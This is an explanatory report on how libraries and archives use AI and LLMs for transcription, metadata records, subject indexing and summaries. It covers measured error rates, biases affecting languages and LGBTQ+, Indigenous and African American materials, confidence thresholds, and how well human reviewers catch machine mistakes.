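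To test more directly whether models transcribe what is on the page, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026), in *Reading or Guessing?*, altered individual characters in printed Ancient Greek and Arabic texts. They gave the altered texts to five vision-language models and to traditional OCR systems. In both languages, every vision-language model strayed further from the altered text than the traditional systems did, probably because these models rely more on what a passage would normally say.

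James gives a small example from the US National Archives, in which the AI transcription had the letter "A" where a volunteer had written "[illegible]." Neither matches the original text, but readers of the volunteer's version can see that something is missing.

Using another LLM to correct the transcription may not help. *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources (2026)* found that adding an LLM made the overall results worse for every system it tested. In one case, the LLM changed the correct Latin word *possessores* to the Spanish *poseedores*. The same study cites earlier evidence that the effect of LLM correction varies considerably with the language and the quality of the original transcription, so an archive would have to test it on its own documents.

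### The 4-H records

In *‘Appears to be about’*, Wise, Fenlon and colleagues (2026) tested what a small archive could expect from a free chatbot. They had ChatGPT 4o write records for 140 scanned items from the history of 4-H, a large American youth organization with an archive maintained by volunteers. The records used Dublin Core, a simple metadata standard with 15 fields. The researchers kept the prompts informal and didn't explain the collection, to imitate ordinary use by people without AI training.

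They then adapted a coding scheme from existing guides to metadata quality. It covered accuracy, completeness, and whether a record followed Dublin Core, contained unwarranted assumptions, marked guesses as guesses and gave enough context to be useful. Each record went to one of five coders. Early on, a second coder reviewed 40 of the records, and the team discussed the results to agree on how to apply the scheme.

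On average, about 70 percent of the fields in a record were accurate, which leaves about four errors in a typical record of 14 fields. Some of those errors are weak evidence of how well the chatbot reads documents, because nobody had told it who owned the rights to an item or which collection it came from. But the coders also accepted some very vague answers, such as "4-H Subcommittee" as the creator of a set of minutes, although the document named a specific person. The study had no human-written records for comparison, so it can't show how the chatbot compares with a volunteer.

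The individual mistakes are more informative than the average:

- ChatGPT described a scan of a videotape as a brochure. The tape's cover named a production company, "The Production Center at Arthur Young," and ChatGPT listed Arthur Young as the brochure's creator.
- It sometimes took the date of digitization from a filename and gave it as the date of a historical document.
- It assigned items to plausible collections that didn't exist, such as a set of "cooperative extension system reports."
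- It invented a transcription, including headings and contact information, and then wrote a record that matched it.

In the last case, a reviewer would have had to check the scan to find the problem, because comparing the record with the transcription would have shown nothing wrong.

On average, 81 percent of the "unknown" entries ChatGPT made in a record were justified, but it made only about 1.5 of them per record. It occasionally qualified its guesses with phrases such as "likely" or "appears to be about," but more often it presented them as facts, so confident wording didn't show that a statement was based on evidence.

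ChatGPT 4o could also add useful context. For example, it correctly identified a "Mr. Pressler" in the *Congressional Record* as Senator Larry Pressler. Wise and colleagues conclude that the records are useful rough drafts if a person checks every item. ChatGPT 4o is an old model, and a newer one with a better prompt would probably make fewer mistakes.

### A classroom test

Published papers should be easier to describe than archival items, since they state their titles and authors. In spring 2025, students in an advanced metadata course at the University of North Texas asked chatbots for Dublin Core records of papers they had already read. *Integration of generative artificial intelligence (GenAI) in metadata training* (Zavalina, 2026) analyzed 13 submissions. Students using ChatGPT reported one to seven accuracy errors per record, and one student using Microsoft Copilot reported 11.

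These counts are too low, because Zavalina found further errors that most of the students had missed. One student found none of the several errors in a record from Gemini. Another submitted a record that ChatGPT had written for the wrong paper.

The prompt contained a link to the paper. One student suspected that ChatGPT couldn't open some of the links and uploaded the paper as a PDF instead. A chatbot that can't open a document may still write a complete record, so a library using one should first check that the model has received the text.

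### JSTOR Seeklight

Seeklight is a commercial tool that JSTOR built for describing digitized archives. It received an award from the Society of American Archivists for its contribution to archival description. An archivist uploads scans of photographs, posters or documents and can enter background information about the collection in a "Context Box." Seeklight then fills in 15 fields for each item:

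- title, description, creator and date
- subject headings, named people and organizations, and keywords
- type, resource type, format and language
- publisher, volume, issue and coverage, which includes places and periods

In October 2025, JSTOR added transcription of handwritten and typed documents, according to Information Today's *JSTOR Seeklight Adds Transcript Generation* (2025). Archivists can edit the transcripts or replace them with their own.

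American University Library has published detailed results. In *Making Hidden Collections Visible*, Davis, Mundt and Nellis (2026) report on a review of 180 protest posters from the 1960s and 1970s:

| Field | Posters whose field needed no changes, out of 180 |
|---|---|
| Title | 174 |
| Description | 152 |
| Creator | 73 |
| Subject headings | 20 |
| Named people and organizations | 5 |

The fields that did badly mostly depend on an approved list. Seeklight didn't check names against an authority file, and many of its subject headings needed only edits such as adding a place. The free-text fields did well, partly because posters tend to state their message in large letters.

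A description can be accurate and still leave out what researchers want to know. Seeklight described one poster as showing "three men in military and political attire." Staff identified them as Richard Nixon, Hubert Humphrey and Henry Kissinger. Researchers searching for Nixon would not have found the poster by its original description.

Seeklight did much worse on folders of real-estate files, a use JSTOR had advised against. It reads only a sample of a folder's contents. Its description of one 111-page file looked plausible but mostly repeated what the archivist had typed into the Context Box. That information was probably correct, which makes the problem harder to notice, but it would have fit many other folders in the collection equally well.

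American University tells users that such records contain AI-generated metadata and may not be fully accurate. Davis and colleagues estimate that Seeklight has roughly tripled the library's metadata production. The estimate is early and comes from a library that helps JSTOR develop the tool. Staff had fully reviewed only two of the five test collections.

At first, Seeklight generated transcripts and descriptions separately. JSTOR has since enabled it to use the transcripts when generating descriptions. This should make the descriptions more specific, but a misread name could also spread through a record, as "Thurni Island" did.

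### Summaries in catalogs and search tools

Libraries also use LLMs to summarize books. *Augmenting cataloguers* (Korpet and Rees, 2025) describes a prototype the two built at Manchester Metropolitan University to draft MARC records for unusual items such as self-published works. It filled in chapter titles and the field 520 summary, which staff often didn't have time to write. They planned a version that would show the cataloger its transcription before generating the record, so the cataloger could correct a misread name once, before it reached several fields.

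Some summaries never become part of a catalog record. Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers, displays one-sentence machine-written summaries, which leave little room for a study's limitations. JSTOR's AI research tool summarizes documents and answers questions about them. According to a University of San Francisco guide, the tool retrieves text from JSTOR, and an LLM then writes a response based on it, with links to the documents.

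Links let readers check a summary, but the linked document may not support it. Links may also make readers less careful. Aydin, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Lighthouse*, cite earlier research in which even random citations increased people's trust in a chatbot's answers.

Lighthouse, a chatbot for civil rights archives in South Carolina, combines two ways of answering questions. One uses an LLM, which can respond to almost any question but doesn't cite its sources. The other selects from answers that experts have written or reviewed, with sources attached. These answers are safer, but they cover only the questions the experts anticipated.

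### When a rough description is better than none

Often, the fairest comparison for a machine-written description is no description at all. Wise and colleagues cite research suggesting that 70 to 80 percent of institutions' archival collections remain unprocessed, though some of those studies are about 20 years old. Northeastern has more than 75,000 undescribed photographs from the *Globe* alone. The US National Archives has too many digitized items for people to describe, so it uses AI to describe them and volunteers check the results.

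Facklam's test shows that even imperfect descriptions can help readers find photographs. A cataloger chose 441 keywords that readers might use to find the 100 photographs, and Gemini's titles and abstracts covered 391 of them, or 89 percent. Without item descriptions, a keyword search would have found none of the photographs individually. Even the "Thurni Island" record would come up in a search for *seawall* or *Coast Guard*, and a reader who opened it could look at the photograph.

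This argument is weaker for names and dates. Someone who limits a search to the 1960s won't see a photograph from 1968 that software has dated 1986, so they can't notice the mistake. The argument also doesn't apply when people already know more than the software. Seeklight titled one American University photograph "Three men eating watermelon on a bench," but the donor had already supplied the men's names. American University Library's *Policy on the Use of AI-Generated Descriptive Metadata* (2025) accordingly treats AI as most useful where staff have little information about an item.

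Members of the OCLC working group wanted clear standards for how many errors are acceptable, but they had found little research comparing AI with professional catalogers. One said that machine transcripts needed to be "good, but not perfect." A rough record is easier to justify if somebody will improve it later. Korpet and Rees's department has never had a full-time cataloger, so it may never improve some of its basic records.

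## Which works and people are described less well

A library that accepts rough records also needs to know which works will get the roughest ones. Errors can occur mostly in records for books in certain languages or about certain people, and an accuracy figure for the whole catalog won't show this. Such bias can come from the vocabulary, past records, the rarity of a topic, or an LLM's training.

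### Where the bias comes from

Even a perfect program can only assign the terms in its vocabulary. *Increasing the Discoverability of LGBTQ+ Materials* (Tanaka, Michael and Slutskaya, 2024) quotes the librarian Joan Marshall, who wrote in 1972 that the Library of Congress's terms presumed a reader who was white, Christian, male and straight. Until 2025, LCSH still used the heading *Indians* for the Indigenous peoples of the Americas. According to the Library of Congress's *Project Overview*, the Library replaced it with *Indigenous peoples--America* on the advice of librarians from Indigenous nations, and changed or cancelled 179 headings in total. In mid-2026 the Library was still working on *Indians of North America* and similar headings.

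Vocabularies also lack terms. The Swedish *QUEERLIT database* project built a list of 913 terms for LGBTQ+ fiction, and only 208 had a match in Sweden's general subject headings. A program limited to those headings couldn't assign the other 705.

Classifiers also repeat the gaps in the records they learn from. *The Sexual Scene* (1973) covers topics including marriage, abortion, homosexuality and sexual assault, but Tanaka and colleagues found that its record at Emory University had only one heading, *Sex customs--United States*. A classifier trained on many such records would seldom suggest a heading for homosexuality.

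Rare topics, which lowered the classifiers' scores in the German benchmark, are hard to assign even when every record is excellent. Golub and Ihrmark (2025) report in *Exploring AI Capabilities in Indexing Swedish LGBTQ+ Fiction* that the Queerlit database has 2,420 records. A classifier would have to learn 913 terms from these records, and for many terms it would probably find only a few examples.

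An LLM can suggest terms without library records, but it works better for some languages and communities than for others. It may interpret a Korean summary less accurately than an English one, or fail to identify an allusion that many gay readers would recognize.

### How an average can hide a loss

Suppose a library has 950 books in English and 50 in Korean, and each book has one correct heading. The library replaces its indexing program with a new one:

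| | English books with the right heading | Korean books with the right heading | All books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old program | 570 of 950 (60%) | 25 of 50 (50%) | 595 of 1,000 (59.5%) |
| New program | 665 of 950 (70%) | 15 of 50 (30%) | 680 of 1,000 (68%) |

Overall accuracy rises by 8.5 points, but readers can now find only 15 of the Korean books by subject instead of 25. Because these books make up 5 percent of the collection, they hardly affect overall accuracy. The new program could get every one of them wrong and still be 66.5 percent accurate.

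Tang publishes separate results by language, which makes such losses visible. In the test, an embedding model uses a book's title, author and any summary to pick 200 headings from the full list of about 515,000. The headings are in English whatever the language of the book. The score is the share of the book's correct headings that appear among the 200, not counting correct headings that aren't complete entries in the list.

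Tang compared a large commercial model from OpenAI with a much smaller one that can run on a library's own computer. Tang then fine-tuned the small model on other books from the same catalogs, which took about 15 minutes and cost less than a dollar.

| Language | Books | OpenAI's large model | Small model | Small model, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 393 | 0.710 | 0.477 | 0.696 |
| German | 132 | 0.651 | 0.447 | 0.704 |
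| Chinese | 114 | 0.600 | 0.346 | 0.618 |
| Russian | 112 | 0.543 | 0.260 | 0.505 |
| Japanese | 99 | 0.537 | 0.313 | 0.593 |
| Arabic | 95 | 0.540 | 0.314 | 0.689 |
| Korean | 79 | 0.517 | 0.322 | 0.668 |
| All books tested, including other languages | 1,483 | 0.623 | 0.407 | 0.659 |

OpenAI's model did far worse on Korean books than on English ones. Fine-tuning the small model nearly closed that gap, so the difference can't be mainly due to Korean books being harder to describe. The fine-tuned model also had the best overall score, but it did slightly worse than OpenAI's model on English and Russian books. The Russian difference could be due to chance, since it comes from only 112 books.

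The scores may also make some languages look better served than they are. Tang tried the same list of the 200 most common headings for every book. The list contained 22 percent of the correct headings for Japanese books but only 9 percent for English ones. Catalogers had apparently used common headings more often for the Japanese books, and such headings are easier to guess and may be less specific.

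Many languages remain untested. Hindi accounts for about 0.1 percent of Tang's full collection, or roughly 20 books, which is too few for a reliable score.

### Women, older people and social topics in MEDLINE

*Automated indexing using NLM's Medical Text Indexer (MTI) compared to human indexing*, by Chen, Bullard and Giustini (2023), was an early study of bias in MEDLINE's software. They took 20 articles, each from a different medical journal and all published in 2000, before indexers began using the software's suggestions. They ran the titles and abstracts through a public 2011 version of the software and compared its terms with the terms human indexers had assigned.

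Human indexers had assigned both *Male* and *Female* to six of the articles. The software ranked *Male* higher for all six, at an average position of 7 compared with about 33 for *Female*. One of the six was about screening women for abuse, and its abstract didn't mention men. The software also missed the term *Aged* (people from 65 to 79) for four articles. None of their abstracts gave the patients' ages, which the indexers could have found in the full text.

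The software also did poorly on social and ethical topics. For a nursing article about the emotional and ethical side of genetic counseling, it chose 4 terms where the indexer had chosen 13, and it left out *Prejudice* and *Ethics, Nursing*. It gave an article on nurses' job satisfaction the term *Climate Change* but not *Nursing*. It also added *Attention*, because the phrase "attracted the attention" appeared in the abstract.

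Twenty articles are enough to show that these errors happen, but too few to show how often. If the software missed *Aged* in 4 of 20 randomly chosen articles, the true rate could be anywhere from about 6 to 44 percent. These articles weren't chosen at random, because Chen and colleagues took the top results from PubMed, the search engine for MEDLINE, sorted by relevance. The order of *Male* and *Female* is harder to attribute to chance, since six random orders would all agree only once in 32 tries. But a low rank affects searches only if it keeps a term out of the final record. Chen and colleagues say that their results don't generalize.

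The National Library of Medicine has since replaced this software, and the current program, MTIX, is much better at terms such as *Male* and *Aged* as a group. According to the National Library of Medicine (2024), MTIX is still weaker on psychology, sociology and policy than on organisms, chemicals, diseases and anatomy. Research on discrimination or access to care is therefore probably harder to find by MeSH term than research on a drug.

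Some errors affect one group in particular. *Characterizing curation* reports that the phrase "sex assigned at birth" produced the term *Infant* until librarians complained. The phrase is common in research on transgender adults, so those studies could have turned up in searches about babies.

### Tests on LGBTQ+ fiction

Novels are difficult to index because they seldom state their themes, and older novels about same-sex love often had to be indirect. In a pilot reported in *Using ChatGPT for (semi-) automatic subject indexing of different document types*, Golub, Wang and Widegren (2024) gave ChatGPT-4 and Annif the first 10,000 words of ten Swedish books. Specialist catalogers had assigned these books a total of 39 LGBTQ+ terms. Neither program identified any of the ten as LGBTQ+ fiction.

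That test was rather difficult because the prompt asked for the ten most important keywords without mentioning LGBTQ+ themes, and 17 of the 39 terms were for minor themes, some of which may have come up only later in the books.

In a test presented in September 2025, Golub and Ihrmark gave the models more help by asking them to look for LGBTQ+ themes and including the full list of Queerlit terms in the prompt. They tested four LLMs (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek's chat model) on 78 works from Queerlit. No model had an F1 score above 14 percent when working from the text of the books.

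The researchers also gave the models the catalog records, which already contained the right answers. The best F1 was still 54 percent. A model could have done much better by copying the terms from the records, so the low scores can't be due only to a failure to recognize LGBTQ+ themes. The models may have suggested too many terms, or terms that were close to the catalogers' but not identical. The software also cut off the texts. ChatGPT received only about the first 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is just the beginning of a typical novel.

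The two studies show that a library couldn't have relied on these models to find LGBTQ+ themes in older Swedish fiction. Neither study ran the same test on other fiction, so they don't show that LLMs describe LGBTQ+ novels worse than, say, novels about war. All four models are now outdated. A follow-up project, Linnaeus University's *Queer Metadata in the Age of AI*, is due to finish at the end of December 2026.

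### Indigenous peoples and African American photographs

The 2024 pilot had better results with ten Swedish newspaper articles from before 1914 about the Sámi, an Indigenous people of northern Europe. The researchers found the articles by searching for *lapp*, an old word for the Sámi that many now consider derogatory. ChatGPT-4's terms generally fit the articles well, while Annif made an average of 3.5 mistakes per article and often chose very general terms. The articles discussed the Sámi openly, whereas the novels often only hinted at their themes, which probably explains much of the difference. However, Golub and colleagues assessed whether the terms matched the articles, and a term that matches an old newspaper's view of the Sámi can be one that Sámi readers would reject.

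There is less direct evidence on works by Indigenous authors. Wise and colleagues are working to improve access to Indigenous collections, but they tested ChatGPT on the 4-H records first because they didn't want to experiment with culturally sensitive material before they knew the pitfalls. For now, the concern about these works is based mainly on the old headings and on objections from creators, such as those Bullard collected.

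Roke's *Metadata Remediation through Human-AI Collaboration* describes a project in which archivists at Emory University tested an LLM, Anthropic's Claude, on photographs of African American life. The university holds more than 12,000 of these photographs, dating from the late 1880s to the 1970s. A dealer had assembled the collection, so most of the pictures came with no information beyond what was visible in them. Claude wrote new descriptions, and the project graded them against a standard set of criteria. The descriptions met the accuracy criterion 68 percent of the time and the criterion for up-to-date language 92 percent of the time.

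Most of the accuracy errors were in transcription. In one sample record, the title misspelled the first name of Blanch Thompson, a performer and theatrical manager, as "Blach." Claude also tended to infer personal relationships that the photographs didn't clearly show, and it sometimes missed cultural nuances.

Even so, 96 of the 118 students and staff who compared descriptions preferred Claude's, or a version that combined human and machine work, to the originals. Many of the originals were probably easy to improve on. For example, the one for Thompson's portrait only repeated the caption. But people who like a description can't necessarily tell whether it is correct. The project also had no comparison set of photographs of white people, so it can't show whether Claude was less accurate for Black subjects.

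### Using software to repair old descriptions

Software can also reduce bias by finding outdated language in collections too large for people to read. *Don't Erase, Inform! Detecting and Contextualizing Harmful Language in Cultural Heritage Collections* (2025) describes a tool that had processed more than 7.9 million records. The tool combines an LLM and older language software with a multilingual list of offensive terms, which the developers compiled with members of marginalized communities. When it finds a term, it adds an explanation of the term's history and of how people see it today. Processing that many records shows that the method works at scale, but not how often the tool is right.

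Deleting offensive terms automatically would be risky. *Investigating the Capabilities and Limitations of Machine Learning for Identifying Bias* (2025) reports a discussion among heritage professionals. One recalled a record of a person who had called themselves a "Highland traveler," a term now considered derogatory. Another wanted to keep certain old terms as evidence of trans history. Some libraries therefore change only what readers see. Tanaka and colleagues describe a group of North Carolina libraries whose catalog displays *African American LGBTQ people* in place of *African American sexual minorities*, while searches for the old heading still work.

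A word search also can't find every kind of bias. In the Emory photographs, the problem was often a mismatch between the picture and its description, with no offensive word to search for. Claude could detect strongly biased descriptions, but it was less accurate on milder cases and tended to overestimate bias. At the University of Chicago, an archivist used a program to search more than 1,600 finding aids for potentially harmful language and decide where to begin rewriting. *A Data-Driven Approach to Reparative Description at the University of Chicago* argues that people still have to rewrite the descriptions themselves.

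Adding terms from another vocabulary seems safer, since it leaves the old ones in place. Emory tried this in December 2022 with the Homosaurus, a vocabulary of LGBTQ+ terms. A vendor used a table of rules, without an LLM, to add Homosaurus terms to records that had certain subject headings. The vendor expected to change 15 to 20 percent of the library's roughly 4 million records but changed about 5 percent.

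The program added 559,336 terms, of which 79 percent already had an equivalent in LCSH. Some of these still helped because their wording was different, as when a record with *Bisexuals* gained *Bisexual people*. But the most frequent addition was *Gender identity*, which went into 53,422 records, largely because the rules added it wherever *Women* or *Men* appeared. A biography of a nineteenth-century woman writer could get the term even if it never discussed her gender identity. Someone searching for books about gender identity would have to sort through many on other subjects.

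The program added only *Sexual practices* to *The Sexual Scene*, and nothing for homosexuality, because it could work only from the book's one existing heading. The method therefore helped least with the works that had the poorest existing cataloging. An LLM that read the books could in principle do better, but the results for Swedish fiction suggest that libraries should test this before relying on it.

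The case for software is stronger when nobody on the staff can read a book's language. In the 2024 pilot, ChatGPT-4 assigned ten terms to each of the Chinese and English versions of ten O. Henry stories. On average, 4.7 of the ten terms had the same or a similar meaning in both languages, and the researchers judged that ChatGPT-4 did well in both. This is some evidence that it could read Chinese, but O. Henry was a famous American author, so the test provides little evidence about books that depend on knowledge of Chinese culture.

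Tang's fine-tuned model could help a cataloger find English headings for a Korean or Arabic book at almost no cost. But no cataloger would want to read 200 suggestions, and across all languages the first ten contained only a third of the correct headings. Someone would still have to know enough about the book to choose among the suggestions.

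## How catalogers review machine suggestions

Some libraries have a cataloger accept or reject every term a program suggests. Others have people review only selected records, or let the software add terms to the catalog by itself and have staff check samples afterward.

### Accepting or rejecting each term

In September 2025, OCLC added AI suggestions to Connexion and WorldShare Record Manager, the programs many libraries use to edit WorldCat records. As a cataloger works on a record, the software suggests Library of Congress Subject Headings and class numbers based on the hundreds of millions of records in WorldCat. According to Information Today's *OCLC introduces new AI tools to make cataloging faster and smarter*, each library can decide which suggestions its catalogers see.

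Ex Libris offers a similar assistant in Alma, its library management system. ULiège Library's *Cataloguing with AI in Alma* (2025) says that several universities began testing it in August 2024 and that Ex Libris released it to Alma customers using the MARC 21 format that November. Six catalogers from the library, at the University of Liège in Belgium, took part in the test. Users need a role called "AI Assisted Cataloging," so a library could limit the assistant to experienced staff.

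In both tools, a suggestion enters the record only if a cataloger accepts it. This review is better at catching wrong terms than missing ones. Suppose a program suggests *HeLa cells*, *Medical ethics* and *Genetics* for Skloot's *The Immortal Life of Henrietta Lacks*. The cataloger can reject *Genetics*, but nothing on the screen shows that *Racism in medicine* is missing. To notice the omission, the cataloger has to think about the book independently of the list.

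Sometimes the vendor applies AI before a record reaches the library. ULiège Library describes an effort to use GPT-4o and other tools to fill in missing subjects, summaries and languages in Alma's Community Zone, a catalog that Alma libraries share. A library that uses one of these records presumably receives the additions with it and has no chance to reject individual terms first.

### How a confidence threshold divides the work

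Checking every term takes time, so some libraries have people review only part of the output. MEDLINE's curators choose which articles to review mainly by type and subject. A library can also use confidence scores, which are the program's estimates of how likely each suggestion is to be right. Software publishes the suggestions that score above a threshold, and people review the rest.

Suppose a program assigns one broad subject category to each of 10,000 records and gets 8,000 right. Its accuracy varies with the score:

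| Confidence score | Records | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or higher | 5,000 | 4,800 | 200 |
| 0.7 to just under 0.9 | 3,000 | 2,400 | 600 |
| Below 0.7 | 2,000 | 800 | 1,200 |

The number of errors left in the catalog depends on the threshold and on how many errors the reviewers notice. If *P* is the number of errors in the records published without review, *R* the number in the reviewed records, and *c* the share of those that reviewers catch and correct, then

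$$\text{errors left} = P + (1 - c) \times R$$

With a threshold of 0.9, the library publishes 5,000 records without review, 200 of them wrong. The other 5,000 contain 1,800 errors. If reviewers catch 90 percent of these, 180 remain, for a total of 380. The next table compares this with other policies, assuming each review takes five minutes.

| Policy | Records reviewed | Review time | Errors left if reviewers catch 90% | Errors left if reviewers catch 60% |
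|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 10,000 | 833 hours | 200 | 800 |
| Threshold of 0.9 | 5,000 | 417 hours | 380 | 920 |
| Threshold of 0.7 | 2,000 | 167 hours | 920 | 1,280 |
| Publish everything | 0 | 0 hours | 2,000 | 2,000 |

The scores make review much more efficient. The 2,000 lowest-scoring records contain 1,200 errors, while 2,000 records picked at random would contain about 400. But the result also depends on how many errors reviewers catch. A library that reviews records scoring below 0.9 and catches 60 percent of the errors in them would be left with 920 errors, the same number as a library that reviews only records below 0.7 and catches 90 percent. The first library would also spend 250 more hours on review.

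At a conference in August 2025, the Library of Congress (2025) reported that its models did not yet meet the 95 percent quality threshold it requires for full automation. The program in the example would also miss that threshold overall, but the records scoring 0.9 or higher would meet it, because 96 percent of them are right. A library with a strict threshold could therefore automate part of its work, provided the scores are reliable.

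*Striking the right balance* (Bryant and Dortmund, 2025), which reports on the OCLC working group of metadata managers, warns that confidence scores don't always reflect quality. Scores from different programs also can't be compared directly. In one test, the German National Library kept terms with a score as low as 0.04. A library has to set its score threshold by comparing a program's scores with records that people have cataloged, and repeat the comparison when the program or the collection changes.

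Subject headings are harder to review by score than categories, because a book has several headings. Each score applies only to a term that the program suggested, so a record can have five high-scoring terms and still lack the most important one.

### Automatic publication at the German National Library

The German National Library's software publishes subject terms without waiting for a person. The library stopped having people catalog the subjects of digital publications in 2010. Software began assigning broad subject categories in 2012 and GND terms in 2014. Poley, Uhlmann and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Subject Cataloguing at the German National Library*, describe the current system, EMa, which has been in operation since spring 2022. It works through a list of new publications every day:

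1. It extracts the text from each PDF or e-book file and gets the title from the catalog.
2. It identifies the language and picks the models for German or English.
3. Annif suggests categories and GND terms.
4. EMa writes the results into the catalog record.

For German digital publications, the GND terms come from a lexical matcher and three Omikuji classifiers, one trained on full texts, one on titles and one on tables of contents.

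In 2023, the German National Library's software assigned categories to about 1.33 million publications and GND terms to about 167,000. The volume of GND indexing has since stayed roughly the same; the library's *Benchmarking Automatic Indexing* (2025) reports about 170,000 publications a year. Even at one minute per publication, checking just the categories would take more than 22,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for over a dozen people.

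The library instead checks quality afterward in several ways. One is to compare the category the software assigned to a digital publication with the one a cataloger gave the printed edition. From August 2023 to March 2024, the software assigned a category to 58,828 German digital publications. For 6,571 of them, a cataloger had already categorized the printed edition, and the two categories matched in 5,289 cases, or 80.5 percent. The rate for works that don't appear in print is uncertain, because they may be easier or harder to classify.

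Accuracy varied greatly by subject. The F1 score was 0.95 for law and 0.85 for medicine, two of the largest categories. It was below 0.5 for 18 of the smaller categories, but these had only 163 publications in total, so they hardly affected the average. Poley and colleagues say that quality checks should help decide which groups of publications software can handle and which need people. Given these scores, a library could leave law to the software and have catalogers do the small categories, which would take little work.

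GND terms are harder to assign. In a test on 10,682 German publications, with up to seven terms allowed for each, precision was 0.455 and recall 0.612, so more than half of the assigned terms didn't match the catalogers'. Subject experts who rated an earlier version's terms for 702 publications were much more positive. They considered 38 percent of the terms very useful, 30 percent useful, 22 percent slightly useful and 10 percent wrong. Much of the difference is probably due to reasonable terms that the original cataloger hadn't chosen, although the two tests also used different publications and software versions.

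With an error rate of 10 percent per term, 41 percent of records with five terms would contain at least one wrong term if the errors were spread at random. The true share is probably lower, because errors tend to cluster in difficult works.

Experts also add terms the software missed, and the completed records become training data for later models. The library deploys newly trained models several times a year. This should improve future indexing, but Poley and colleagues don't describe going back to correct terms published from earlier models, and they don't say how many records staff check each year. They acknowledge that wrong terms create "ballast" in the catalog. Kasprzik (2024) reports that the ZBW, a German economics library that also uses Annif, has added its own quality controls to the software.

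Reviewing a random sample lets a library estimate its error rate but corrects only a small share of the errors. If a fifth of the categories are wrong, a sample of 400 records will usually estimate the error rate to within about four percentage points. A collection of 58,828 publications with the error rate above would include about 11,500 wrong categories, and reviewers would find only about 80 of them in the sample. The sample would also include very few works from small subject areas, so a library that wants to know how well it serves those areas has to sample them separately.

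### Whether reviewers notice mistakes

Human review helps only if the reviewer notices the mistakes. People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring, and they can be especially trusting when the answer comes from a computer. No published experiment appears to measure these effects in cataloging. Such an experiment would have two groups of catalogers describe the same books, one without suggestions and one with a program's suggestions, including some known to be wrong.

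Libraries have some indirect evidence of anchoring. Facklam checked Gemini's descriptions of newspaper photographs and rated one abstract completely accurate even though it named the wrong photographer. Anchoring may also help explain why curators at the National Library of Medicine found so few omissions when they started from the software's list of terms.

*Leave the Judgment to Me*, an essay in *Theological Cataloging Bulletin* (2026), describes the LCSH headings an AI tool suggested for a book the essay's author had already cataloged. The book, *Possessed Landscapes* by Tomas Cole, is about conservation and Indigenous sovereignty in Myanmar. The cataloger had considered and rejected a heading for the Salween Peace Park because the book describes how Indigenous communities created the park but has little information about the park itself. The cataloger had also ruled out *Self-determination,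 National*, because the book's idea of sovereignty is opposed to nationalism. The tool suggested both headings, with the park first.

The tool also used *Myanmar* in its headings, although the approved form is *Burma*. A cataloger or an authority check can easily catch that error, but the heading for the park looks reasonable to anyone who hasn't examined the book. *Leave the Judgment to Me* suggests that starting from the tool's list would probably have led to less exploration and superficial headings.

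This is plausible, but the essay doesn't test it, since it covers only one book, which the cataloger had analyzed before seeing the suggestions. That careful analysis wasn't perfect either. The cataloger later thought that *Autonomy* had deserved more consideration, a heading this tool didn't suggest but another might have. Suggestions can broaden a cataloger's thinking as well as narrow it, as Holstrom found when chatbots raised topics missing from the record for a history of cycling.

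The best experimental evidence on how people review machine suggestions comes from other fields. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested category, presented as the output of an AI system. The suggestions for the first 10 images were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20 percent of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 percent.

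These figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so they don't show how the radiologists would have done without suggestions. Cataloging is also a different task, because a book has several acceptable headings, and a cataloger can look up a heading's meaning and see which other books have it. The study therefore can't be used to estimate how many errors catalogers miss. It does show that trained professionals can follow a wrong suggestion in their own field, and that experience reduces the problem without eliminating it. Catalogers are probably most at risk from plausible errors, such as *Digital divide* for Noble's book on racism in search engines, because software can't catch those.

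A library could test how well its reviewers catch errors by adding known errors to the suggestions and counting how many they find. It could also have catalogers write down a book's main topics before they see the suggestions. Medical librarians now testing MEDLINE's software plan to do something similar. Listing topics first for every book would reduce anchoring but also lose some of the time savings.

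### Whether suggestions save time

OCLC, a vendor, has reported savings of up to 20 minutes per title in a pilot, but that figure is the best case, not the average. A good test would time the same catalogers on comparable books with and without suggestions, then have someone else judge the records without knowing how they were made. No such test of subject cataloging appears to have been published. Aycock's comparison with CatalogerGPT was informal, and the tool's daily limit distorted it.

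*Leave the Judgment to Me* gives several reasons to doubt that suggestions save much time. A cataloger has to check that each suggested term is approved and appropriate. Some suggestions will be terms the cataloger would never have considered, and investigating those is wasted effort. The cataloger also has to find the terms that the program missed. Software can look up each heading to check that it is approved, but the other tasks still require knowledge of the book.

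Saving time may also lower quality. If a cataloger normally spends 15 minutes exploring a book and the vocabulary, but accepts a list of suggestions in five, the library saves 10 minutes. Timing alone doesn't show whether the cataloger skipped routine searching or the work that would have revealed that a suggested subject was wrong.

### What professional guidance requires

Member libraries of the Program for Cooperative Cataloging (PCC) create records to shared standards. In September 2024, the PCC charged a task group with writing principles and best practices for AI. According to the PCC, the principles were to make clear that AI should "augment, not replace" catalogers' work and was not a viable way to reduce staff. The group submitted its final report on October 16, 2025. *Robots in the Catalog* (Oliver and Echols, 2026) reports that the PCC discharged the group on December 11.

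Two members of the group later presented its recommendations in a webinar. The American Library Association (ALA, 2026) summarizes the guiding principles in the announcement, which lists the quality and efficiency of metadata, human guidance and review of AI output, existing standards of accuracy, and the requirement that AI benefit both cataloging and society.

A library that requires human review must still decide what that review involves. A cataloger could read much of a book before approving its headings, or glance at the list and click "accept." Both count as review, but only the first is likely to reveal that a heading names the wrong topic. Keeping existing standards is also an imprecise goal, because trained catalogers often disagree about the same book.

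In their 2025 progress report, *Assessing the Application of AI and Machine Learning in Cataloging and Metadata*, Chou and Choi (2025) say that the task group was still drafting its best practices and discussing how a record should show that a machine had contributed to it. Kate James of OCLC, who also served on the task group, presented practices from a separate OCLC working group that December. *Striking the right balance* (James 2025) advises libraries to test a tool's error rate, costs and ease of use before adopting it, to use confidence scores as part of their quality checks, and to record the origin of AI output that nobody has reviewed. This last recommendation implies that libraries will publish some metadata without review.

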